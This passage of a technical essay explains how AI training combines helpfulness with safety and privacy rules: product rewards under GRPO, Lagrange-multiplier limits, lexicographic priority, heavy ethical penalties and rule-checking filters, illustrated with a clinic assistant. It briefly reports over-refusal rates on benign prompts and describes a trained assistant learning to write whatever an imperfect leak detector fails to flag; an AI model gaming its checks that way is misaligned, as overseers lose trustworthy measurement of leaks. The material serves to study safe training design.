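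The formula is also more lenient than the stated aim of maximising helpfulness while strictly following the policy, because it acts as a gate only when the safety score is 0. A mildly violating response with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.7 earns 0.63, more than the 0.60 earned by a fully compliant response with a helpfulness of 0.6.

The product has the opposite problem when helpfulness is low, because safety then has little effect on the reward. Raising safety from 0 to 1 adds 0.9 to the reward of a response with a helpfulness of 0.9, but only 0.1 to that of a response with a helpfulness of 0.1. Suppose a group contains one safe and one unsafe response at each of these helpfulness levels. The safe responses get rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, and both unsafe ones get 0. Under GRPO, the advantages would be 1.72 for the more helpful safe response, −0.40 for the less helpful one, and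 −0.66 for both unsafe ones. Training would therefore discourage the less helpful safe response more than half as strongly as the unsafe ones. If helpfulness were 0 for every response, safe and unsafe responses would all get a reward of 0.

Counting good refusals as helpful reduces this problem, because a safe response can then earn a high score even when the request is unacceptable. Builders can also score violations below the worst clean response, as *Need to Know* does by giving them −1.

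OpenAI has kept using safe-completion training, at least in name. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists this training as a feature of every GPT-5 model, and its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on safe completions and uses the safe completion rate as the primary metric in tests with challenging prompts, and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) keeps that section. A section title and a metric don't show whether the reward is still a plain product, and OpenAI may well have changed the formula since 2025.

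The trade-off hasn't disappeared. OpenAI reports that the share of safe responses to dual-use biology prompts rose from 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra. On benign biology prompts, the share of responses without an unnecessary refusal fell from 98.9% to 97.8%.

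## Limits in place of weights

A clinic manager who can't say how much satisfaction would make up for a leaked phone number may still be able to say how much leakage is too much. Builders can use that figure in training by choosing one term to maximise and setting a limit on each of the others. For the clinic's assistant, they might maximise average satisfaction while keeping average leakage to at most 0.20, average cost to five cents, and rule violations to 1% of conversations.

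Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, after the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The builders no longer choose the weights, but most training algorithms still need a single number to maximize, so the usual method calculates the weights during training.

### From a limit to a multiplier

Take just the leakage limit and call it d. Write S(π) for the average satisfaction of a policy π and L(π) for its average leakage. The Lagrangian combines them as

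𝓛(π, λ) = S(π) − λ·(L(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or positive. At any fixed λ this is a weighted sum with a leakage weight of λ, plus a constant λ·d that doesn't affect which policy is best. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore maximise it.

A weight can enforce a limit if an imagined opponent sees the policy and then chooses λ to minimise 𝓛. If the policy leaks more than d, the opponent can push 𝓛 towards minus infinity by raising λ without bound. If the policy keeps within the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves S(π). The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest satisfaction among those that meet the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) sets out this argument and the training procedure that follows from it.

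In practice the trainer plays both sides in small steps. The policy moves to increase 𝓛, and λ moves to decrease it. Since 𝓛 changes with λ at a rate of −(L(π) − d), the update for the multiplier is

new λ = max(0, λ + η·(measured leakage − d))

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the assistant exceeds the limit, falls while it leaks less than the limit allows, and stops at zero. With η = 0.1, a measured leakage of 0.50 against a limit of 0.20 raises λ by 0.03.

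Once λ has reached the right level, tightening the limit d by a small amount ε lowers the best attainable satisfaction by about λ·ε. A multiplier of zero means that the limit doesn't reduce satisfaction, usually because the best policy would have met it anyway. A multiplier of 5 means that cutting average leakage by one more percentage point would lower satisfaction by five points. Builders who find that trade-off absurd should probably reconsider the limit.

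### A limit of 0.20 at the clinic

With λ as the leakage weight, option C (send everything useful) wins below 0.6 and option A (keep everything local) wins above it. Suppose training always finds the best policy for the current λ, the limit is 0.20, η is 0.1, and λ has reached 0.585. The next five steps are:

| Step | λ | Best option | Leakage | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.585 | C | 0.50 | +0.03 |
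| 2 | 0.615 | A | 0 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.595 | C | 0.50 | +0.03 |
| 4 | 0.625 | A | 0 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.605 | A | 0 | −0.02 |

The multiplier then returns to 0.585 and the cycle repeats. Over five steps, A comes up three times and C twice, which is the 60:40 mixture of A and C, with an average leakage of exactly 0.20 and an average satisfaction of 0.72. Raising the limit to 0.21 would allow C 42% of the time and raise satisfaction to 0.726. This gain of 0.006 for an extra 0.01 of leakage confirms the rate of 0.6 units of satisfaction per unit of leakage.

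Option B, which sends part of the data, is never chosen. It meets the limit and has a satisfaction of 0.70, but the multiplier acts as an ordinary weight at every step, and no weight ranks B first. To get B, the builders have to apply the limit to each patient. That rules out C and every mixture containing it, and B is then chosen because it is better than A.

Requiring the assistant to treat all these patients alike would also select B, even with a limit on the average. Szepesvári thinks there is good reason to rule out random choices, since a website or a car that acts at random is hard to hold to account. But he shows that ruling them out makes the general problem much harder. With many situations and actions, just checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

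The swings are smaller if the trainer also penalises drift from a reference model. With the same reference model as before (equal chances of A, B and C) and β = 0.1, the multiplier can settle at about 0.68, where the assistant chooses A about 42% of the time, B 29% and C 28%. Average leakage is again 0.20, and more than a quarter of patients still have half their private items leaked.

### Why the right weight isn't enough

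Running this procedure once and then training a system with the resulting weight, λ = 0.6, may not be enough, even though the values match. At λ = 0.6 the highest attainable 𝓛 is 0.72, the same as the best satisfaction under the limit, while at λ = 0.5 it is 0.75 and at λ = 0.7 it is 0.74. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier proof that this match, called the absence of a duality gap, holds for constrained reinforcement learning in general.

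But at λ = 0.6, A, C and every mixture of the two tie for best. The tied policies include the right policy, but also one that always chooses C and exceeds the limit by 0.30.

Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that finding the right weight is enough. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has a best policy that never randomises, but in a problem with limits, every best policy may have to randomise. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy earns the same on average, but only playing all three equally often is safe against an opponent who can adapt. Similarly, the right policy at the clinic is the 60:40 mixture of A and C, because it is the only mixture that leaves λ unchanged.

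Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which no weights make the right policy the only optimal one. An agent moves between three places. It has to spend at least a third of its time at place 1, at least a third at place 2, and otherwise as much time as possible at place 0, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. The solution is to toss a fair coin at every step. Suppose instead that the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step at place 0, λ₁ at place 1 and λ₂ at place 2. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to place 0 every second step and spends half its time there. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays at place 1. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward, including the coin toss.

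To solve this, they train a policy that takes the multiplier λ as an extra input, using a whole range of values, and keep updating λ once the agent is in use. The multiplier then works as a memory. When the agent has spent too little time at place 1, λ₁ grows until the agent goes there.

They prove that such an agent meets its limits in the long run with probability one if some policy meets them by some margin and the measurements are unbiased. Its average reward is within η·B²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far a single score can be from its limit. For the clinic, with η = 0.1 and B = 0.30, the gap is at most 0.0045. In a larger simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it did so in all 100 runs.

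An assistant built this way would track how much data it had leaked. After a few conversations with high leakage, it would switch to A until average leakage fell back within the limit. It would meet the limit in the long run, but how much of a patient's data it sent would depend on who had used the assistant just before, which seems hard to explain to the patient.

Builders who don't want to keep a running account have to be careful about when they stop training. In the clinic's five-step cycle, the last saved version of the assistant chooses either A or C, and there is a 40% chance that its choice breaks the limit. Averaging all the policies from training would solve this in theory, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that this would require storing every version of the network.

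In real training, the policy also lags behind the multiplier because it needs time to relearn. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues updated the two together in the three-place example, λ₁ took about 382,000 rounds to pass the value at which the agent should have switched, but the agent didn't switch until about round 390,000. In between, the agent failed to meet the limit and the multiplier overshot.

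Szepesvári argues that most researchers get the relative speeds wrong by updating the multiplier slowly and the policy fast. In his small simulation, this left the policy swinging between its two extremes. When he reversed the speeds, the policy settled on the right mixture, though slowly and with plenty of oscillation. He says he hasn't seen a complete proof that the approach works.

### Is one reward enough?

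These results bear on a larger dispute about whether maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities found in natural and artificial intelligence, such as learning and perception. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that it is. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, makes a similar claim about goals in his reward hypothesis.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) objects to the assumption that the reward is a single number. It argues that a single reward is the special case, because a system that can handle any number of rewards can also handle one. The paper quotes Silver and colleagues as holding that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. On their view, learning with several objectives is the special case, and solutions to special cases don't usually generalise.

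They also argue that weighted sums miss some good compromises, and that a single number can't represent a strict order of priority. A system that sees only the merged number never learns how its actions affect each aim, so it has no basis for adapting when priorities change. They add that animals seem to keep their drives separate. Pain needs an immediate response, hunger can wait for hours, and different biological systems deal with each. They accept that one number may be enough for some abilities, such as imitation.

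The argument about missed compromises is weaker when only averages count, because randomly mixing policies can achieve those compromises. Limits provide a stronger argument, since even with mixing, a fixed reward may not determine which mixture the agent learns. Neither argument refutes Silver and colleagues, whose claim is about which abilities could emerge from maximising some reward. An agent could become very capable while pursuing the wrong mixture of A and C.

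Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that builders usually can't write a given requirement as one reward. The proof covers rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several aims. A single reward can rank all policies the way such a rule does only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Maximising one term subject to a threshold on another therefore can't be written as a single reward, except in trivial cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets or one that no policy can exceed.

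The argument depends heavily on requiring the reward to rank *all* policies correctly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some reward can always express a task if the task is just one desired policy that never randomises. For the clinic, a reward of 1 for B and 0 for anything else would do. They prefer the stricter test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. That seems right for language models. At a weight of 0.6, a policy that always leaks half the patient's items scores the same as one that never leaks any, and training could stop at either.

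Defenders of the single reward can reasonably reply that one reward at a time is enough, as long as something else tracks the constraints and adjusts that reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the constrained problem this way. They add λ to what the agent observes, and for each λ the agent follows one ordinary reward. Szepesvári's position is close to this. He thinks the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints, but still advises researchers to work on single-reward algorithms because constrained algorithms rely mostly on them.

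### Averages and bad cases

Keerthana and Gupta propose a mental health assistant that would maximise a reward that includes engagement while keeping expected emotional or ethical harm below a threshold, with the usual multiplier update. The limit holds only on average, and only once training has succeeded, though they say it guarantees that emotionally unsafe actions stay below a measurable level of risk. Their reward also subtracts a penalty for safety violations, so the same violation could count towards both the penalty and the limit.

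A limit on average leakage lets low leakage in easy cases offset high leakage in hard ones. Suppose half of the clinic's conversations are about parking and opening hours, and leak nothing. An average of 0.20 across all conversations then allows 0.40 on the other half, so the assistant can use C for 80% of the letters about medical bills. If the share of parking questions grows, the limit allows even more leakage in the letters. Szepesvári uses a two-state example to prove more generally that the best policy under a limit can depend on how often each starting situation occurs, which never happens in an ordinary problem without a limit.

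One remedy is a separate limit, with its own multiplier, for each kind of conversation or group of patients. Another is to limit something other than the average. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) covers two such limits, which give different answers at the clinic:

| Limit | Best policy | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
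| Average leakage of at most 0.20 | A for 60%, C for 40% | 0.72 |
| No more than 5% of patients above 0.20 | B for 95%, C for 5% | 0.71 |
| Average of at most 0.20 over the worst-affected tenth | B for everyone | 0.70 |
| At most 0.20 for every patient | B for everyone | 0.70 |

The second row is a chance constraint. The third limits conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. Giving everyone B protects individual patients and lowers average satisfaction by only 0.02 compared with the mixture.

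To enforce such limits, the 2023 method lets the system observe its accumulated cost and reduces the reward when that cost exceeds the limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a harsher design by Sootla and colleagues, in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the budget runs out, so that the system should almost surely stay within it. The 2026 method keeps the reward bounded, partly because this allows proofs of bounds on how far the system falls short. GRPO couldn't use an infinite penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Builders who need certainty have to stop the action itself, for instance with a filter that checks it before it takes effect.

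### Constrained GRPO

Researchers were applying multipliers to language models by 2023. Girgis and colleagues point to two methods from that year, both extensions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, maximised a reward subject to limits on safety-related costs. Constrained RLHF, by Moskovitz and colleagues, set thresholds on the separate parts of a combined reward model to prevent over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a score after it has stopped tracking quality.

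Girgis and colleagues applied the idea to GRPO in 2026. For each limit, a response gets a violation indicator of 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The average indicator is the violation rate, so builders can state a limit as a percentage, such as "at most 1% of responses", which is easier to discuss with a lawyer than a weight of 0.35.

The multipliers are shares that add up to 1, including a share for the main reward. Each limit k has a number z_k that rises while the violation rate is above target and falls while it is below, and

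λ_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_R) + e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

where z_R belongs to the main reward. One limit can take over nearly the whole update when it needs to, but no multiplier can grow without bound. In this form the price of a limit is λ_k divided by the main reward's share, so a price of 0.6 corresponds to shares of 0.375 and 0.625.

The order of summing and normalising matters even more here than with fixed weights. If the trainer sums the terms before normalising, it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the multipliers. Raising the multiplier on collisions then also changes the influence of comfort and of every other limit, and a term with a large spread can outweigh one with a higher multiplier. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each term within the group before applying the multipliers.

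They acknowledge that this no longer maximises the original Lagrangian. Normalising inflates the penalty on rare violations, for example. But the distortion probably does less harm than it would with fixed weights, because the multiplier keeps adjusting until the actual violation rate reaches the target.

The first test was a simple game on a ten-by-ten grid. An agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, which covered a fifth of the squares, and recharging before its battery ran low. The limit on each type of violation was 1%. When the trainer normalised the terms before summing them, learning was steadier across five runs, and the agent let its violation rates rise to the limits to reach the goal. When the trainer summed the terms first, both rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there. The multipliers were small, but the effective weights on the penalties were much larger and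 noisier.

Girgis and colleagues count using up the allowance as a success, because the agent then does better at its main task. For privacy, this has a drawback. An assistant with a 1% limit on leaked diagnoses will leak them 1% of the time if that helps it write better letters, and nothing in the reward encourages it to leak less. Builders who want fewer leaks could keep a small fixed penalty alongside the limit.

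The second test used a driving model with three billion parameters. The limits required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each at least 99% of the time. Within those limits, it maximised an average of measures such as progress and comfort. The overall score for a scene is zero if the car breaks a basic rule. In the synthetic scenes, the car starts from a disturbed position and has to recover.

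| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Overall score as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Best fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Limits, terms summed first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Limits, terms normalised first | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Limits, using PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 |

On the real scenes, only the versions with limits improved on the original model. On the synthetic scenes, the version that summed the terms first did slightly worse than the original model, and the other two versions with limits did better. Using the overall score as the reward is a gate, and it failed as gates tend to, because any violation removed the rest of the signal. The best fixed weights put 80% on the drivable area. The multipliers also concentrated on the drivable area at first, but when the car began to collide more often, after about 2,500 steps, they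 shifted towards collisions, which fixed weights can't do. In the version that summed the terms first, the drivable-area multiplier climbed almost to its maximum and the model still missed that target, while progress, which had almost no weight left, kept increasing.

Even so, the best version didn't meet its limits on the real test scenes, which Girgis and colleagues chose for their difficulty. It stayed in the drivable area in 92.8% of them, up from 78.9%, and avoided collisions in 95.7%, up from 95.3%, but the target for both was 99%. It also made less progress along its route than before.

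The mathematics experiment shows the same gap between training and testing. Models answered grade-school problems, with short answers as the main reward and limits on correctness, format and giving a whole number. It may seem odd to make correctness a limit and brevity the goal, but the limit is there to stop the model from buying brevity with wrong answers. Girgis and colleagues set the correctness target according to what each model could manage:

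| Model size | Target | GDPO | Limits, summed first | Limits, normalised first | Limits, using PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

Normalising first and then applying multipliers clearly beat GDPO at every model size, although a heavier weight on correctness might have helped GDPO too. All the models met their targets on the training problems but missed them on the test problems, by 4 to 10 points with Girgis and colleagues' method. Girgis and colleagues call this a small shift, which seems to understate the gap for the three-billion-parameter model. A builder who needs 90% in use would have to train to a stricter limit and then check the result on new cases.

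Multipliers don't reliably prevent interference between terms either. In Lu and Jiang's mathematics experiments, a small Qwen2.5 model trained with multipliers still lost accuracy, though a small Qwen3 model didn't. They also warn that multipliers can become unstable when the problem isn't convex in the policy's parameters, and it generally isn't for a neural network.

### Adjusting weights at YouTube

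*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that YouTube uses to order the videos it suggests. The system maximises a measure of long-term user satisfaction, subject to minimum levels for several secondary objectives.

The engineers at first combined the objectives with fixed weights. Whenever they added a feature or changed the model, the balance between objectives shifted, and they often had to search for new weights. The clinic would have the same problem. Suppose a better remote model raises C's satisfaction from 0.90 to 0.92. At a fixed weight of 0.6, C now beats A outright, and leakage jumps to 0.50 because of an upgrade that had nothing to do with privacy. Under a limit of 0.20, the multiplier would move to 0.64 and average leakage would not change.

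Wu and colleagues made the system recalculate the weights during training. It measures the effect of a set of weights using videos that it has moved to the top of the list at random, which reduces the bias from its own earlier choices. It then looks for the weights that disturb the main objective least while keeping the combined score sufficiently correlated with each secondary reward. With one secondary objective, the weight is zero if the correlation is already high enough, and otherwise just large enough to reach the required level. A Lagrange multiplier behaves the same way, but here the system solves for the weight directly instead of approaching it in small steps.

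The balance became much steadier. In one example from a live system, the same change to the model's architecture moved a secondary objective by 13.15% before the new method and by 1.46% after it. The limits apply to a correlation that stands in for the totals YouTube cares about, so meeting them doesn't guarantee a minimum for those totals. Engineers also still tune some constraint settings with live experiments, although they may need to do so less often.

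### Choosing limits that training can meet

A limit needs a justification as much as a weight does. Sometimes a law, a contract or a published error rate provides one. Where nothing does, the multiplier can help the builders assess their first guess, since it measures how much the objective would improve if they loosened the limit slightly. This doesn't always settle the choice. At the clinic, the multiplier is 0.6 for every average limit between 0 and 0.50, so it gives no reason to prefer 0.20 to 0.10.

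Limits can also be impossible to meet together. Suppose the builders want to minimise cost while keeping average leakage at or below 0.05 and average satisfaction at or above 0.65. With leakage at 0.05, the assistant can use C for only a tenth of patients, and satisfaction reaches 0.63 at most. The multipliers on leakage and satisfaction then keep growing, and cost ends up with almost no influence. Girgis and colleagues warn that one impossible limit can stall progress on the others. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them during training. Builders could also train briefly on only the terms that have limits, to find out what is attainable before setting the limits.

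It is hard to measure whether an assistant meets a very low limit. If violations occur in 0.1% of responses and each update uses 512 responses, about 60% of batches contain no violations, and a batch with exactly one shows a rate of about 0.2%. With a limit of 0.1%, the multiplier falls after most batches and rises after the rest, even though the true rate equals the limit. A smaller step size reduces these swings, but it also slows the multiplier's response when violations really do become more common.

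A limit also applies only to the leakage the detector measures. If a text search misses half of the leaked items, an assistant with a measured leakage of 0.20 has an actual leakage of 0.40. False alarms cause the opposite problem. If a detector flags 5% of harmless responses, even an assistant that gives only harmless responses will exceed a 1% limit, and the multiplier will keep rising until the assistant learns to write whatever the detector doesn't flag.

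## Rules that always come first

A limit on leakage still lets an assistant leak up to that limit, and at every step of training the multiplier determines how much extra satisfaction offsets a leak. Some builders want a rule that no gain elsewhere can outweigh. They can rank the rule above everything else, attach a penalty so large that breaking the rule never increases the total reward, or block forbidden actions before they take effect.

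### Privacy first, then satisfaction

Strict priority, also called lexicographic order, compares options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. If the clinic puts privacy first, the assistant compares A, B and C on leakage alone, and A wins because it leaks nothing. Satisfaction would matter only if another option also leaked nothing. The rule never adds the two scores, so changing the units of either doesn't affect the choice.

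The clinic can soften the rule with a tolerance, so that small differences on the top term count as ties. If the rule is "Leakage up to 0.20 is acceptable, then maximise satisfaction", A and B tie on privacy, and B wins because its letter is better. B would also win under a gate at 0.20, but if every option leaked more than 0.20, only strict priority would still pick the one that leaks least.

### Learning a strict order

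Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed two kinds of algorithm for this. In one, the system learns to estimate, separately for each term, how much reward will follow from each action. It keeps the actions whose estimate on the top term is within a tolerance τ of the best, narrows that set the same way on each later term in order, and picks at random from the actions left. It also occasionally tries random actions, less often as training goes on.

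At the clinic, a tolerance of τ = 0.20 on leakage keeps both A and B. Their satisfaction scores differ by only 0.10, so the same tolerance on satisfaction would also keep both, and the assistant would choose between them at random. The builders therefore need a smaller tolerance for satisfaction, which the general version of the algorithm allows.

Some tolerance is necessary because learned estimates contain errors. If two letters leak equally but their estimates differ by 0.001, an algorithm with zero tolerance would choose between them based on that error and ignore satisfaction. Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the right policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance τ is smaller than the smallest real difference between two actions, but they acknowledge that builders generally can't know that difference in advance. With a larger τ, the total loss on the top term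 can reach τ/(1 − γ), because the tolerance applies at every step. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 per step can add up to a loss of 1.

The other kind of algorithm adjusts the policy directly, as PPO does. It improves the top term until progress stops and records the level reached. It then improves the next term while Lagrange multipliers keep the top one within τ of that level. In practice these steps run at the same time, with faster updates for the higher-ranked terms. Builders don't have to guess what level of safety is attainable, as they would if they set an ordinary limit. But the tolerance applies to an average, so at τ = 0.20 the clinic would get the 60:40 mixture of A and C rather than B.

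Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three methods for constrained reinforcement learning. In a grid world with unsafe squares and some random movement, a neural-network version of the first kind was the safest but never earned any reward. Two versions of the second kind were about as safe as the better comparison methods and earned the most reward. At a simulated road junction, every method crashed about as often as an agent acting at random, but the agents still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. A clinic might disagree, since an assistant that can't learn to protect records should probably stop rather than keep improving the letters it writes. The algorithms also don't guarantee safety during training.

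### Strict priority in a language model

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *SPA*, applied the idea to language models, with harmlessness or honesty ranked above helpfulness. They put the order into the training data because, they argue, optimising a large neural network fully for harmlessness before starting on helpfulness isn't feasible. The model writes several answers to a prompt, grades each one on both aims, and then writes an improved answer. A filter discards prompts where the improved answer doesn't beat all the others on both grades, or where the grades vary too much or not at all. The remaining answers form pairs, and the preferred answer in each pair has the higher harmlessness grade or, if those tie, the higher helpfulness grade.

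On one safety dataset, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmlessness from 9.62 to 9.90 out of 10 and its helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14, with GPT-4o as the judge. Huang and colleagues also trained models on weighted combinations of the two grades. The model with 90% of the weight on harmlessness was equally harmless but scored only 6.17 for helpfulness. The improvement is clear, but the improved answers and the filter may account for much of it. On a second dataset that the model hadn't trained on, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 and helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26, which strict priority allows.

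The training is less strict than the pairs suggest. Each pair's influence grows with the difference between the two answers' total grades, where the total is harmlessness plus helpfulness. If one answer is a point safer and a point less helpful than the other, the totals match and the pair has no influence, even though a strict order should matter in this kind of case.

### A penalty that nothing can repay

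Builders who prefer ordinary reinforcement learning can give ethics a very heavy weight in the reward. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, proved that this can work for an agent with its own goal and two ethical scores, a penalty for breaking norms and a bonus for praiseworthy acts. A policy is ethical if no policy scores higher on either. If such a policy exists, some finite weight on the ethical scores makes every optimal policy ethical, and each of these policies also pursues the agent's own goal as well as an ethical policy can.

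The proof starts with an unethical policy that is optimal at the current weight. Its lead over an ethical policy on the agent's own goal is fixed, and so is its ethical shortfall. The weight multiplies only the shortfall, so a large enough weight makes the ethical policy score higher. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so a single weight can be large enough to make every unethical one score lower than an ethical one. Some deterministic policy is always optimal, so above that weight it must be ethical.

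If "ethical" at the clinic means leaking nothing, A is the only optimal choice at any weight above 0.6, the point where its score passes C's. To get B instead, the builders can count leakage above 0.20 as one violation and anything less as none. A and B then both comply, and B scores highest at any penalty above 0.20.

The finite number of policies matters. Suppose the assistant could leak any fraction of the details, and satisfaction were 0.60 + 0.4·√leakage, so the first few details helped the most. At weight w, the best leakage would be (0.2/w)², which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero.

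To find the weight, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute the policies that are best at some weight, identify the ethical one, and solve for the point where it overtakes the rest. Their example is a small game in which garbage blocks an agent's path. These are the three policies they found, with expected returns:

| Policy | Own goal | Norms | Praiseworthy acts | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
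| Throws the garbage at another agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Moves it aside without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Takes it to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

With a weight of 0.71, an ordinary learning algorithm did learn to take the garbage to the bin.

### Detecting violations with logic

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a program called a normative supervisor to decide when to apply a penalty, based on written rules. Some rules state duties, and others state when one action counts as another. In a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, the only duty is to be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. At each step, the supervisor translates the current situation and the rules into a formal logic, and a theorem prover checks whether they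 forbid the chosen action. If so, the agent gets a penalty of −1.

The logic allows exceptions, which ordinary penalties handle poorly. For instance, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A clinic could forbid sending a patient's records to another company unless the patient has agreed.

Neufeld trained one agent with a weighted penalty and another with strict priority and a threshold of zero violations. The supervisor can also act as a filter that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, so Neufeld tested the agents with and without it. After 9,000 training games on a small board with one ghost, the results over 1,000 test games were:

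| Training | Filter | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Weighted penalty or strict priority | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Points only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Weighted penalty or strict priority | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The weighted penalty and strict priority produced the same policy, as the theory predicts when the weight is large enough, but it still ate a ghost in roughly one game in seven. With the filter on, the same agents ate almost no ghosts and won slightly more games, so most of those violations were avoidable. The filter did badly on its own because it blocked an agent that had never learned to plan around the rule.

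In a larger maze with two ghosts, Neufeld's agents estimated values from a few features of the board. The agent with a weighted penalty ate 0.034 ghosts per game and won 91.9% of games. The agent with strict priority stayed where it started because it could not break the rule there.

### Why a finite weight can fail

The theorem applies to optimal policies, but training produces approximate ones. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) states that the agent behaves ethically once its policy is close enough to the optimal one. The policy may have to be very close. At a weight of 0.61, A scores 0.600 and C scores 0.595, so C comes within 1% of the best possible reward even though it always leaks half the patient's private items.

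The heavy weight determines only which policy comes first and doesn't put the others in the right order either. A letter as good as A's that leaks 1% of the items scores 0.594 at this weight, less than C, although strict priority would rank it far above C. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that a single reward generally can't rank all policies as strict priority does.

The required weight also depends on what the assistant can gain. For example, after the remote-model upgrade that moved the multiplier to 0.64, an assistant trained at a weight of 0.61 would again get more reward by leaking. Recalculating the weight exactly isn't practical for a large model. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) say in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that the exact method can't be used with deep neural networks, so they search for suitable penalties by trying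 out samples.

Under GRPO, if the weight is far above the minimum, one very low score shrinks the differences between the other responses' advantages. At a weight of 100, if one letter in a group of eight leaks half the items, a difference of 0.12 in satisfaction between two letters that leak nothing becomes a difference of only 0.007 in their advantages.

A huge weight also magnifies the penalty for false alarms, and it doesn't penalize leaks that the detector always misses. If the detector wrongly reports in 1% of detailed letters that half the items leaked, the average reward for detailed letters falls by 0.50, which is more than the difference in satisfaction between A and C.

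### Blocking forbidden actions

A filter works outside the reward. It checks each action the assistant proposes and blocks any that are forbidden, however much reward they would earn. Neufeld describes earlier filters, called shields, that use rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "this must never happen". A shield combines these rules with a simplified model of the environment to keep the agent out of unsafe states.

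If the rules, the model and the readings of the current state are all correct, a shield can guarantee compliance even when the policy is badly trained. It can also protect people during training, while the agent is still trying things out. But builders have to write the rule precisely in advance, recognise the facts it depends on, and predict which safe-looking actions lead to a position where every remaining action breaks the rule.

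Neufeld's supervisor doesn't need a model of the environment, which makes it easier to build, but it can't look ahead. In the larger maze, a supervised agent sometimes got trapped between two edible ghosts and had to eat one. The supervisor then allows the actions that break the fewest rules. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns a road is private only on reaching it and has to turn back, when it could have planned another route. Training with penalties teaches the agent to plan, and the supervisor catches most of what training misses. In that maze, the agent ate 0.021 ghosts per game with both methods, 0.034 with penalties alone and 0.043 with the supervisor alone.

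*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) presents the supervisor as a separate module that enforces ethical rules on behaviour an agent has already learned. A clinic whose rules change can therefore edit the module without retraining the assistant.

For language models, the strength of the guarantee depends on what the filter has to check. A program can reliably stop the assistant from attaching a medical record to a call to the remote model, but it can't reliably tell whether a paragraph of free text hints at a diagnosis. *PolicyGuard*'s checker is a language model, so it can detect more in the text but can also make mistakes. If a leak would be very serious, restricting which records the assistant can open is probably safer than inspecting what it writes.

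### Should some duties have no price?

The argument for strict priority is that some acts should be ruled out however much they would gain. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the example of a robot sent to buy an object, which should never decide to steal it. Under a weighted sum, whether the robot steals depends on how much time or money stealing would save. Even their own solution only makes theft lose more reward than it gains in one particular environment, and a more valuable object could make stealing the better choice.

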